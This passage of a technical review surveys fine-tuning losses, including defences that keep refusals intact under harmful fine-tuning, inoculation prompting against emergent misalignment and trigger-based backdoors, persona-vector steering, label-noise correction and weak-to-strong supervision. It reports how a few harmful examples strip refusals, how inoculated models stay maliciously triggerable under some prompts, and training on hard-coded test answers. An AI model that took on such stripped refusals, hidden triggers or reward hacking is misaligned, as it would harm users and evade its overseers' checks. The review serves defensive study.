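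Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, trains on the easier half of UltraFeedback and discards the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, its win rates were 9 to 16 points higher than those of ordinary DPO. The order of the remaining pairs made little difference, so leaving out the hard pairs accounts for most of the gain. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because they chose to keep half of the data after seeing results on the same 805 AlpacaEval prompts, though a different judge scored those results.

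In terms of excess loss, Selective DPO uses the reference model's loss but not the current model's. It skips pairs that a reference model trained on other data predicts poorly, but it doesn't skip pairs the current model has already learned. Wrongly labelled pairs would also be expected to have high loss under such a reference model. Gao and colleagues tested that explanation by reversing the labels of the hardest 40 per cent of pairs in a smaller, cleaner dataset. Performance still fell when training reached those pairs, and they conclude that wrong labels are not the main cause. But the test rules out only that most of those labels were wrong. If 30 per cent had been wrong, reversing them all would have made 70 per cent wrong. Pairs whose two responses are nearly equal in quality would also be harmful whichever way they were labelled.

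A comparison of model sizes supports their view better. With Qwen2.5 models, the best share of that dataset to train on rose from 64 per cent of the pairs at 3 billion parameters to 81 per cent at 14 billion. Wrong labels are still wrong for a larger model, so at least some of the pairs that hurt the small model must have contained something a larger one could learn.

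## Protecting safety behaviour during fine-tuning

A chat model loses its habit of refusing harmful requests more easily than it loses most of its knowledge. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. On a separate test, the model complied with 1.5 per cent of harmful requests before this fine-tuning, 22.4 per cent after two training steps, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six.

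Refusals are fragile because they depend on the first few words of the response. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1 per cent of its test responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues made the version without safety training begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmful compliance fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent. Conversely, when they started the chat version's response with five tokens of a harmful answer, it complied 42.1 per cent of the time.

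Safety training had therefore changed the model's predictions mainly at the start of the response. There, a harmful training answer contradicts the model's confident prediction of "I cannot", so the log loss produces its largest gradients. Newer models show the same pattern. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning cut the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models.

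Fine-tuning on harmless data can do some of the same damage. Chat models often open ordinary answers with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in a task dataset usually start straight away. Qi and colleagues found that this mismatch produces large gradients at the first tokens, and suggest that the resulting updates also disturb refusals. On a database-query task, compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.5 to 13.6 per cent in the first ten steps, and was 14.9 per cent after more than 600.

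### A constraint on the first tokens

Qi and colleagues' remedy is a loss that measures each target against the aligned starting model. With p₀ again standing for the target's probability under the frozen starting model, the loss for the token at position t is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{p}{p_0}\right).$$

Its gradient is that of the log loss multiplied by

$$w = \frac{2}{1 + (p/p_0)^{\beta_t}}.$$

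This is DPO's weight applied to a single token and doubled, so that it equals 1 at the first step. It falls as the target becomes more probable than it was at the start, and β sets how fast:

| β | Weight after a 2-fold rise | After a 10-fold rise | After a 100-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

The weight depends on the relative change in p, but it still favours probable targets, because only an improbable target has to rise a hundredfold to become likely. In Lin and Ie's single-example calculation with β = 2, a target that starts at p = 0.1 reaches 0.5 after 6.8 units of time, compared with 1.6 for the log loss. A target that starts at 0.001 takes about 62,500 units, compared with 6.2 for the log loss and 998 for the loss 1 − p, so the constraint is much stricter than DFT at this setting.

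Such a strict constraint on every token would prevent most learning, so Qi and colleagues concentrate it where the refusals are. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The table shows what happened to Llama 2 7B Chat in two separate kinds of training, one on the 100 harmful examples and one on GSM8K, in per cent:

| Loss | Harmful compliance after harmful examples | GSM8K accuracy after GSM8K training |
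|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.5 | 25.5 |
| Log loss | 88.9 | 41.7 |
| β = 0.1 for all tokens | 86.2 | 39.4 |
| β = 2 for all tokens | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Stricter for the first five tokens | 4.6 | 37.4 |

Constraining the first five tokens preserved most of the refusals and about three quarters of the gain in mathematics. With a second model, Gemma 1.1 7B, the constraint did not reduce performance in mathematics, and harmful compliance after fine-tuning on the harmful examples was 1.9 per cent, compared with 81.6 per cent without the constraint.

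Part of this protection comes from a slower start. Because every weight is 1 at the first step, a few full-sized updates can break the refusals before the constraint takes hold. Qi and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps when they used the constraint, but not in their main runs with the log loss. In their follow-up tests on the harmful examples, compliance was 89.4 per cent with the gradual start alone, 29.1 with the constraint alone and 4.6 with both, so the constraint provided most of the protection. On a harmless task, summarising dialogues, the log loss led to 23.4 per cent compliance with an ordinary start and 3.8 with a gradual one. Adding the constraint lowered that only to 3.2. Developers with clean data may therefore need little protection beyond a gradual start.

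### Later tests of the constraint

The constraint assumes that the harm begins in the first few tokens. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, tested it both on ordinary harmful examples and on examples where the harmful text comes later in an otherwise useful answer. They also tested their own loss, which uses two reference models. The table gives harmful compliance in per cent, and the useful part of the mixed answers is a dialogue summary:

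| Model | Position of harmful text | Log loss | Constraint on first tokens | Two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Start | 87.8 | 25.2 | 2.1 |
| | Later | 77.2 | 74.7 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Start | 91.5 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| | Later | 90.0 | 82.7 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Start | 95.1 | 21.5 | 1.8 |
| | Later | 83.3 | 74.1 | 40.9 |

The constraint did better when the useful part was a mathematical solution, roughly halving compliance for Llama and cutting it by more than a third for the other two. But its weakness at later positions is hard to fix with a larger β. Once a harmful answer has begun, the starting model assigns fairly high probability to the next words, so preserving its behaviour there does little to discourage them.

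An and colleagues' second reference is a copy of the model whose safety training they have deliberately undone. If a is the target's probability under the aligned model and b its probability under the broken one, their weight is very nearly

$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{2a}{a+b}\right).$$

A target with a = 0.01 and b = 0.09 gets a weight of 0.2. An unfamiliar number in a medical calculation, to which both models assign a probability of 0.01, keeps a weight of 1. Comparing the two models can therefore distinguish between targets to which the aligned model assigns similarly low probabilities. An and colleagues acknowledge that this works only for kinds of harm that the broken model has learned.

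Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, found that Qi and colleagues' constraint gave uneven results on newer models. They mixed 500 harmful examples into 4,500 from an ordinary task. Qwen2.5 7B reached 81.7 per cent on GSM8K with the log loss but only 56.0 with the constraint, slightly below its score before training. With the constraint, it complied with 10.9 per cent of harmful requests on one safety test and 80.0 per cent on a harder one, so a single test can make the protection look much better than it is. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B learned the mathematics at least as well with the constraint as with the log loss, but still complied with 78.5 and 42.5 per cent of requests on the harder test.

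Their alternative, PACT, restricts particular words instead of positions. They compared aligned and unaligned versions of Qwen2.5 7B on harmful questions and picked the 50 tokens whose probability alignment had raised most, such as "I" and "cannot". Adding 5 to the logits of these tokens in the unaligned version cut harmful compliance from 33.5 to 0.5 per cent, while doing the same to random tokens had no such effect. During fine-tuning, PACT penalises changes in how the model divides probability among these 50 tokens. After fine-tuning with PACT, Qwen2.5 7B scored 80.9 per cent on GSM8K, and its compliance on the harder safety test was 29.5 per cent.

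PACT also has to correct for a reference model that complies with harmful text. Wang and colleagues blend the aligned model's usual prediction with one it makes without seeing the user's request. Adding this step cut compliance from 51.5 to 10.5 per cent in a test on news classification. Using the 50 tokens instead of the whole vocabulary had cut it only from 73 to 69 per cent. Freezing the weights does not by itself make the reference reliable, because a frozen model's confidence still depends on its prompt.

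### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but keeps the log loss unchanged. The developer adds an instruction to each training prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes it after training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with mathematical answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits when trained on these answers without the added instruction. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, though still often in capitals.

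The proposed explanation is that the instruction weakens the push on whatever it makes more likely. Suppose the first Spanish word has probability 0.001 under an ordinary prompt and 0.9 when the prompt asks for Spanish. The instruction then reduces the push on that word from 0.999 to 0.1. The capitals remain as surprising as before, so the model still has to learn them. With inoculation, unlike DFT, the developer chooses which part of an example gets a weaker push.

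Tan and colleagues also applied it to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious in general. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the general malice on three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. In another test, half of 12,000 coding examples contained a trigger phrase and insecure code. An instruction that the assistant was evil only when the prompt contained an unusual token largely prevented the trigger from working, even though the instruction didn't name the trigger phrase. Calling the assistant evil without that condition was much less effective.

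Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, asked whether models still learn the useful part of flawed data. They trained Qwen 2 7B only on programs that passed the one test shown in the prompt by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before. Inoculation also reduced reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers, and toxicity in replies to online posts. Small changes in wording could matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction far less effective.

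Prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally inoculated better. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxicity and 0.57 for both agreement with users and cheating by Mixtral, another model. Wichers and colleagues offer a simple formula for this. If the data show a trait at level D, and the prompt already raises the untrained model to level E, then training changes the trait under ordinary prompts by

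$$k\,(D - E),$$

where k measures how well the change carries over from one prompt to the other. Suppose k is 1, the data show the trait at 90 and the model starts at 10. Ordinary training raises the trait by 80. With a prompt that already produces a level of 70, training raises it by only 20.

In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1 in most of 32 measurements. The formula also predicts an observed failure. A model trained for empathy and inoculated against playfulness learned neither, because asking for playful answers had already made its answers more empathetic.

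### What surprise does not explain

Some inoculation prompts work without visibly drawing out the trait. None of them made the Qwen 2 base model cheat before fine-tuning, yet they reduced the cheating it learned. A prompt could raise a cheat's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand without a cheat appearing in a small sample. The initial push towards cheating would barely change, which makes the explanation incomplete, but it isn't ruled out because the model would need fewer steps to learn the cheat.

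A rival explanation is that the model learns to show the trait only when the prompt contains the instruction or something like it. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found evidence for both explanations in *Shifting the Gradient*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on malicious answers and had another model score its malice from 0 to 100. Fixed prompts with neutral or random content prevented almost none of the increase in malice, so having a different prompt at test time is not enough. But consistency also mattered. In a test on sycophancy, the sycophancy score was 94.1 without protection, 41.1 when each example got one of three inoculation prompts at random, and 5.6 on average with a single fixed prompt. If the prompts worked only by making the training answers less surprising, varying them should weaken the protection less than this.

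If the trait remains tied to particular prompts, ordinary tests can miss it. With certain system prompts, Tan and colleagues could still make their inoculated models broadly malicious. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same for GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code, even under some benign system prompts. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tests for such hidden triggers with rewordings of the training instruction, its negation, and harmless sentences that share its keywords. Wichers and colleagues found that two of their six models also became more willing to misbehave on request.

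Leaving the instruction off some clean examples might weaken the tie to particular prompts, but the developer then has to separate clean examples from those that show the unwanted trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested the effect of sorting mistakes. When some examples of the unwanted trait lacked the instruction, the trait leaked into ordinary behaviour at every error rate tested. Mistakenly adding the instruction to clean examples made comparatively little difference.

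### Preventative steering

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a related method in 2025 that acts on the model's internal activations. They collect a model's responses with and without a trait, such as malice, and subtract the average activations without the trait from those with it to get a persona vector. Preventative steering adds this vector to the activations throughout fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. According to Lambert, the model then no longer has to move in the vector's direction to fit the data.

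Grant and colleagues compared steering with inoculation at strengths that interfered about equally with a harmless habit, writing in capitals. After training on strongly malicious data, the model's malice score was 91.7 without protection, 33.3 with steering and 31.6 with inoculation. Both methods also reduced its use of capitals from 99 per cent to just over 50 per cent. Stronger settings prevented nearly all the malice but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals.

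The two methods scored similarly but affected training differently. Inoculation lowered the log loss on the malicious answers, as the surprise explanation predicts, but steering could raise it at the strengths that gave protection. Grant and colleagues then measured how each example pushed the activations along the persona vector. Without protection, the examples pushed them towards more malice. Inoculation brought this push close to zero, and steering reversed it. Removing this part of the gradient weakened steering's protection but left inoculation's intact, so the change in the push cannot fully explain either method.

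### Protecting an unwanted trait

A loss that keeps a model close to its starting predictions does so even when those predictions are bad. Suppose a chat model wrongly refuses to tell a carer the safe dose of a common painkiller, and a developer fine-tunes it on examples that answer such questions. The model gives "I cannot" a higher probability than the opening words of the right answer, just as it does with a harmful answer, so Qi and colleagues' constraint slows the correction too. DFT and EAFT would also slow it.

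The experiments on constrained losses by Qi, An, Wang and their colleagues do not test this risk, because they all start from models whose refusals are worth keeping. A direct test would start from a model with an unwanted behaviour, train it on examples that correct it, and compare prior-leaning losses with the log loss at the same level of new skill.

Grant and colleagues' experiments come closest, although they used the log loss and training data that displayed the bad trait instead of correcting it. They first made models malicious and then continued training them on malicious answers. For the most malicious model, steering lowered the final score by 61 points compared with unprotected training, while inoculation with three prompts lowered it by less than one point. Single fixed prompts did slightly better on a moderately malicious model, lowering its score from 34.3 to 25.6 on average,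 but steering lowered it to 2.1.

Wichers and colleagues' formula suggests a reason for the difference. A model that is already as malicious as its training data has no more malice to learn from that data, so an instruction to be malicious changes little. Steering can make the model more malicious than the data, and training then makes it less malicious. A developer can use steering in this way to remove a trait that the starting model holds confidently, but only after identifying the trait and collecting examples of it.

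## Deciding whether the label or the model is wrong

A developer who steers a model away from malice already knows that the model is wrong when it disagrees with a label. In most fine-tuning data, nobody has checked which of the two is wrong. But the developer may know roughly how many labels are wrong and which mistakes annotators tend to make, which is enough to calculate how much weight to give a label.

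### The weight that follows from a noise rate

Suppose that a share η of the labels comes from a noise distribution and the rest are true, and let n be the probability that noise picks the label in question. If the model's p is right, this label turns up with probability (1 − η)p + ηn. The corrected log loss is minus the logarithm of that sum. Its gradient is the ordinary log-loss gradient multiplied by

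$$w = \frac{(1-\eta)\,p}{(1-\eta)\,p + \eta n}.$$

By Bayes' rule, w is also the probability that the label is sound. With 10 per cent noise, the weights are:

| p | Noise picks this label half the time | Noise is uniform over 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.9998 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.99999 |

If wrong labels are tokens drawn uniformly at random, even a label to which the model assigns low probability is almost certainly correct. A random token would match a particular label only once in 50,000 draws, and a model probability of 0.01 is 500 times higher. An improbable label is much more suspect when it matches a popular misconception.

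Knowledge about the annotators, expressed as a noise distribution, can also separate the two Australian examples, which p and entropy cannot do. Suppose that careless annotators name Sydney as the capital half the time and Canberra 1 per cent of the time. If the model gives the label a probability of 0.01 in both cases, the label Sydney gets a weight of 0.15 and the label Canberra gets 0.90.

The weight still depends on p being accurate. If the model assigns a label a probability of 0.01 when 0.3 would be right, and noise picks that label half the time, the label gets a weight of 0.15 instead of 0.84. An overconfident model therefore gives sound labels too little weight, even if the developer knows the noise exactly.

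Dividing the numerator and denominator by 1 − η simplifies the weight to w = p/(p + c), where c = ηn/(1 − η). If c is the same for every label, the weight is close to 1 when p is well above c and roughly proportional to p when p is well below c. TaiLr's weight has the same shape, apart from a constant factor. DFT's weight is proportional to p everywhere. The formula approaches this only when c is well above 1, which requires most labels to be noise, so believing that a tenth of the labels are wrong doesn't justify DFT's weight. At that noise rate, if a target has p = 0.5 and noise picks it half the time, the formula gives a weight of 0.9, while DFT gives 0.5.

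In Lin and Ie's single-example calculation, the learning time with the corrected loss equals the time with the log loss plus c times the time with the loss 1 − p. Starting from a probability of 0.0001, a model using the corrected loss takes 564 units of time to learn the label Sydney and 20 to learn Canberra. For either label, the log loss takes 8.5 units and the loss 1 − p takes 9,998. The corrected loss can therefore slow the learning of a label that is probably wrong much more than it slows the correction of the model's own confident errors, provided that the developer has described the noise correctly.

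### Estimating the noise

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, treat the general case, in which the noise depends on the true class. They describe the noise with a matrix whose entries give the chance that annotators label one class as another. They prove that if the matrix is correct and invertible, minimising the log loss corrected with it on noisy labels gives the same predictions as minimising the ordinary log loss on clean labels.

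Suppose that 54 per cent of the labels on a repeated question give answer A, 36 per cent give B and 10 per cent give C, and that C comes entirely from noise. Training with the corrected loss gives the answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. This removes the mistake and keeps both good answers, whereas the loss 1 − p would put all the probability on A. But if C is the right answer and only a tenth of the annotators knew it, the corrected loss removes it too. When each question has a single label, the corrected loss is still lowest at p = 1, so the model fits a wrong label anyway, only later.

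Patrini and colleagues estimate an unknown matrix of labelling probabilities from examples whose true class is clear. If a network trained on the noisy labels assigns a 10 per cent probability of "dog" to an unmistakable picture of a cat, they estimate that about 10 per cent of cats are labelled "dog". This method is hard to apply to text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need a matrix with 2.5 billion entries, and it still wouldn't account for "Sydney" being a common mistake on one question and a rare one on most others.

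Another approach uses the model's confidence to infer which labels are wrong. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026), which deals with finding names in text, fits two overlapping distributions to the model's confidence scores and treats tokens in the more confident group as correctly labelled. The score is the probability of the model's top label, even if the annotator chose a different one, so this split alone counts a token as correctly labelled when the model confidently disagrees with its label.

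*Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) trains a model with a noise matrix and then blends the model's predictions with the original labels. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls this blending label refurbishment and distinguishes it from reweighting. If the model is wrong, refurbishing the label trains it to repeat its mistake, whereas giving the example a low weight only leaves the mistake uncorrected.

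### When predictions become labels

In semi-supervised learning, most of the data has no labels, so models are often trained on their own predictions. Training on a wrong prediction makes the model more confident in it and more resistant to later correction. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied this effect, known as confirmation bias, in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*.

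They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with labels for only 500 or 4,000 of the pictures. After each pass through the data, the classifier's predictions became the labels for the rest. The table gives the error rate, in per cent:

| Method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions as labels | 52.4 | 11.4 |
| At least 16 labelled pictures per batch | 35.1 | 10.9 |
| Mixup | 32.1 | 7.2 |
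| Both | 13.7 | 6.9 |

Mixup trains the classifier on blends of two pictures and of their labels, which lowers its confidence. The other remedy is to include enough true labels in every batch. With 500 labels, a random batch of 100 pictures contains only about one that is labelled, too few to counteract the classifier's mistakes.

In a separate test, a classifier trained only on the 500 labelled pictures had an error rate of 43.6 per cent. That test used extra regularisation, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the classifier would have done better without learning from its own predictions on the unlabelled pictures. With 4,000 labels, the early predictions were right more often, and the plain method did far better. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that confirmation bias grew as labels became scarcer, and that adding pseudo-labels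 from another source helped more early in training.

A confidence gate is less dangerous than using the model's predictions as training targets, because it never creates a wrong target. But it still uses the model's prediction to decide how much weight to give a label that contradicts it. Arazo and colleagues' results suggest including some carefully checked examples in every fine-tuning batch as a precaution, and giving them the full log loss.

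### Amplifying a shortcut on purpose

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) use the self-reinforcing effect of a prior-leaning loss. They study shortcuts, such as recognising a boat by the water around it. In one dataset, almost every picture of a given handwritten digit has the same colour. When 99 per cent of the training pictures followed this pattern, a network trained with the log loss recognised 50.3 per cent of digits in test pictures where colour was unrelated to the digit. It recognised 96.4 per cent when the training data did not contain the pattern.

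The shortcut hurt accuracy only because colour is easier to learn than shape. When the task was to name the colour, the same association hardly affected accuracy. On the digit task, the network quickly learned the pictures that fit the association, while its loss on the exceptions rose at first and fell only later.

Nam and colleagues train two networks side by side. The first uses generalized cross-entropy, from the power family, to strengthen the shortcut. The second uses the log loss, with each example weighted by

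$$\frac{\ell_1}{\ell_1 + \ell_2},$$

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log losses of the first and second networks. Suppose the networks give the right label of an ordinary picture probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9. Its weight is 0.09. If they give the right label of an exception 0.01 and 0.5, its weight is 0.87.

The method raised accuracy from 35.3 to 63.4 per cent when 99.5 per cent of the training pictures followed the pattern, and from 77.6 to 85.4 per cent when 95 per cent did. It gives more weight to examples that have a low p under a prior-leaning network, whereas DFT gives less weight to examples with a low p.

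The two-network method depends on reliable labels, however, because networks also learn randomly mislabelled examples late. If both networks give a wrong label a probability of 0.01, the example's weight is 0.5, almost six times that of the ordinary picture. Correctly labelled exceptions and mislabelled examples both break the pattern, so the first network's failure can't distinguish between them.

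### Supervisors weaker than the model

The balance changes when the model being trained is more capable than the person or model supplying the labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this situation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using models from the GPT-4 family. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap the larger model closed between the small model's score and the score of a large model trained on true labels. If the small model scores 60, the large model trained on true labels scores 90, and the one trained on the small model's labels scores 75, it has recovered half of the gap.

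Students trained with the ordinary log loss almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors but sometimes more than 40 per cent when student and supervisor were close in size. When predicting which of two chatbot responses people preferred, students usually recovered about 10 per cent.

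To help the student disagree with its supervisor, Burns and colleagues added a confidence term. For a yes-or-no question, let u be the supervisor's probability of "yes" and s the student's. The student's prediction becomes a hard label h, which is 1 if s is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The student then trains with the log loss on the blended target

$$t = (1-\kappa)\,u + \kappa h.$$

The threshold adapts so that half of each batch gets the hard label 1, which matches the balanced classes in the data. Over the first fifth of training, the weight κ rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

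Training moves the student's logit in proportion to t − s, the target minus the student's prediction. If the supervisor's label is 0.8 and the student's prediction is 0.3, the difference under the ordinary loss is 0.5, so the logit rises. With the confidence term at κ = 0.75, the target is 0.2 and the difference is −0.1, so the logit falls. The confidence term can therefore reverse the pull towards a label, whereas a gate can only weaken it.

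Once κ exceeds 0.5, the target is on the same side of 0.5 as the student's answer, however sure the supervisor is. A label can then change the student's answer only through its effect on other examples. For the largest students, κ passes 0.5 after about 13 per cent of training, so the supervisor's labels have most of their influence before then. The method assumes that by then the student has learned what the task is but not yet the supervisor's mistakes.

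The confidence term raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. As intended, it did this mainly by making the student copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Smaller students did slightly worse with the term, and it sometimes hurt performance when the supervisor and student were close in ability. The balancing step is practical only with a few classes, so it can't be used for open-ended text.

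Burns and colleagues also tried generalized cross-entropy and found no improvement over the log loss. They tried multiplying the supervisor's probabilities by the student's, much as PriFT multiplies the data by the prior. This helped on two tasks but did worse than the main confidence term.

### Mistakes that are easy to copy

A second set of experiments by Burns and colleagues suggests why the results differ so much. They compared two kinds of wrong label at the same error rate. A simple student classifier became much more accurate than its labels when the errors were random. But when the errors came from a supervisor that used a subset of the student's own features, the student reproduced the errors and barely improved on the supervisor.

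They then made copying trivial by adding a sentence with the supervisor's answer to each prompt. With the ordinary loss, students recovered 0.2 per cent of the gap, compared with about 20 per cent on the original tasks. With the confidence term, they recovered 4.6 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent. The student probably learned to copy the supervisor within the first few steps, so by the time the confidence term took effect, it reinforced predictions that already matched the supervisor's answers.

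Burns and colleagues warn that a large model may copy human mistakes more easily than a small model's mistakes, because the large model was trained on so much human writing. If so, their results on the language tasks overstate how well people could supervise models that know more than they do.

### Choosing which weak labels to use

The supervisor's confidence can be used instead of the student's. When Burns and colleagues kept only the labels the supervisor was most confident in, students improved if the labels were about 60 per cent accurate, but not if they were 70 to 80 per cent accurate. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors that depend on the supervisor's accuracy and calibration, and warns against training the student for too long. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025)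 uses the entropy of the supervisor's prediction to set the balance between the log loss and a reversed version of it.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, compared several ways of choosing labels. Their own method trains a small network to predict whether the supervisor's answer is right from its internal activations. The network learns from a different set of questions with known answers. On multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations, the supervisors were the smallest models in the OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families. The table gives the students' average accuracy, in per cent:

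| Labels used for training | OLMo 2 13B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Random selection | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| Supervisor most confident | 75.1 | 85.7 |
| The same, with five worked examples in the prompt | 77.9 | 86.5 |
| Two supervisors agree | 76.7 | 85.1 |
| Reward model's choice | 78.4 | 86.1 |
| Trust function's choice | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| True labels | 81.2 | 87.0 |

Selecting labels by the supervisor's raw confidence worked barely better than random selection for one student and slightly worse for the other. Selecting them with the trust function worked nearly as well as using true labels for both students, and in one test 98 per cent of the labels it kept were right. The Qwen student gained most of its improvement even from randomly selected labels, so better selection could add little.

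The trust function uses true answers to related questions, which the other methods mostly lack. It became less reliable when Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied it to a different kind of task, such as chess puzzles after training on multiple-choice questions. A developer would therefore need some verified answers for each kind of task.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a predictor of whether the student, the strong model, can answer a question correctly. It reports that a predictor trained on one set of science questions worked reasonably well on other tasks. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains when the weak and strong models were closer in size, the same pattern as in the chess puzzles.

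In reinforcement learning, the student's attempts can be used to filter out wrong reference answers. *SwS* (2025) uses a weaker teacher to write the reference answers and discards problems on which the student's success rate is too low. The student rarely makes the same mistake as the teacher, so it almost never matches a wrong reference answer, and the filter removes those problems. But the filter also removes problems that the teacher solved correctly and the student always gets wrong, which are the ones that could correct a confident error.

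The way training reward changes over time may show whether a model is learning anything useful from noisy rewards. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that training reward and test performance rose together for a long period in models that generalised. Models whose training reward levelled off quickly had mostly memorised the answers. Supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning was necessary to avoid this. Combined with further pretraining on relevant text, it let a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learn from scarce data, noisy rewards and rewards computed without true answers, where it had previously failed in all three cases.

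### Checking the disagreements

A model's confidence can show which labels are worth checking even when it cannot settle whether the label or the model is wrong. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions confidently and gets 5 per cent wrong, and that 5 per cent of the labels are also wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. Only the label is wrong on 475 questions, and only the model is wrong on another 475. A loss that always favours the model would be wrong in half of these 950 conflicts, and so would one that always favours the label, as Yuan and colleagues' HyPO does when a reference model disagrees with an annotator. Checking only the conflicts takes less than a tenth of the work of checking every label.

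Collecting more labels is one way to settle a conflict between the label and the model. In the earlier question, 10 per cent of labels are noise, and the noise picks Sydney half the time. If Canberra is the only alternative, an annotator says Sydney 95 per cent of the time when it is right and 5 per cent of the time when it is wrong, so each independent label for Sydney multiplies the odds in its favour by 19. If a calibrated model gives Sydney a probability of 0.01, one label raises it to 0.16, two to 0.78 and three to 0.99. If the model starts at 0.0001, Sydney needs four labels to become more likely than Canberra. An overconfident model can therefore make a correct label seem to need more support than it does.

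The calculation fails if the annotators share a source of error. If a second annotator repeats the first one's mistake 60 per cent of the time, agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.6 and raises the probability of Sydney from 0.16 to 0.23. Asking a second model has the same weakness when both models learned from similar text. In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' comparison, requiring two supervisors to agree improved on random selection for the OLMo student in the table but not for the Qwen student.

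A dataset with only one label per example may record which annotator gave each label. *REALM* uses this information to learn a reliability β for each annotator during training. It treats each label as drawn from the model's prediction with probability β and as a random guess among K options otherwise. The resulting weight is the noise-corrected weight with η = 1 − β and n = 1/K. With four options and p = 0.1, a label's weight is 0.78 if its annotator has β = 0.9 and 0.04 if its annotator has β = 0.1.

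On three datasets with real annotators, REALM beat the best of the alternatives, which included majority voting, by 2.9 points on average. The experiments deliberately combined the most and least reliable annotators, which favours a method that tells them apart. REALM also estimates each annotator's reliability from their agreement with a model that learns from all of them, so an expert who alone knows that Australia's capital is Canberra could look unreliable.

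A verifier can avoid shared mistakes if it tests an answer against evidence rather than another prediction, for example by running a program, repeating a calculation or looking up a conversion factor in a reference work. A reward model is a weaker check because its scores are predictions too. In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' tests, choosing labels with a reward model helped the 13-billion-parameter OLMo student, but the 1-billion-parameter student did 3 points worse than with random selection. A checker that only compares the model's answer with the reference answer adds no evidence about whether the reference is right.

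If checking every conflict would take too long, a random sample can show whether the label or the model is usually right. If a developer checks 100 conflicts and the label is right in 80, the share among all conflicts is probably between 71 and 87 per cent. Conflicts over wording, calculations and facts need separate samples, because a dataset can have reliable facts but arbitrary wording, and a single average would give both the same weight.
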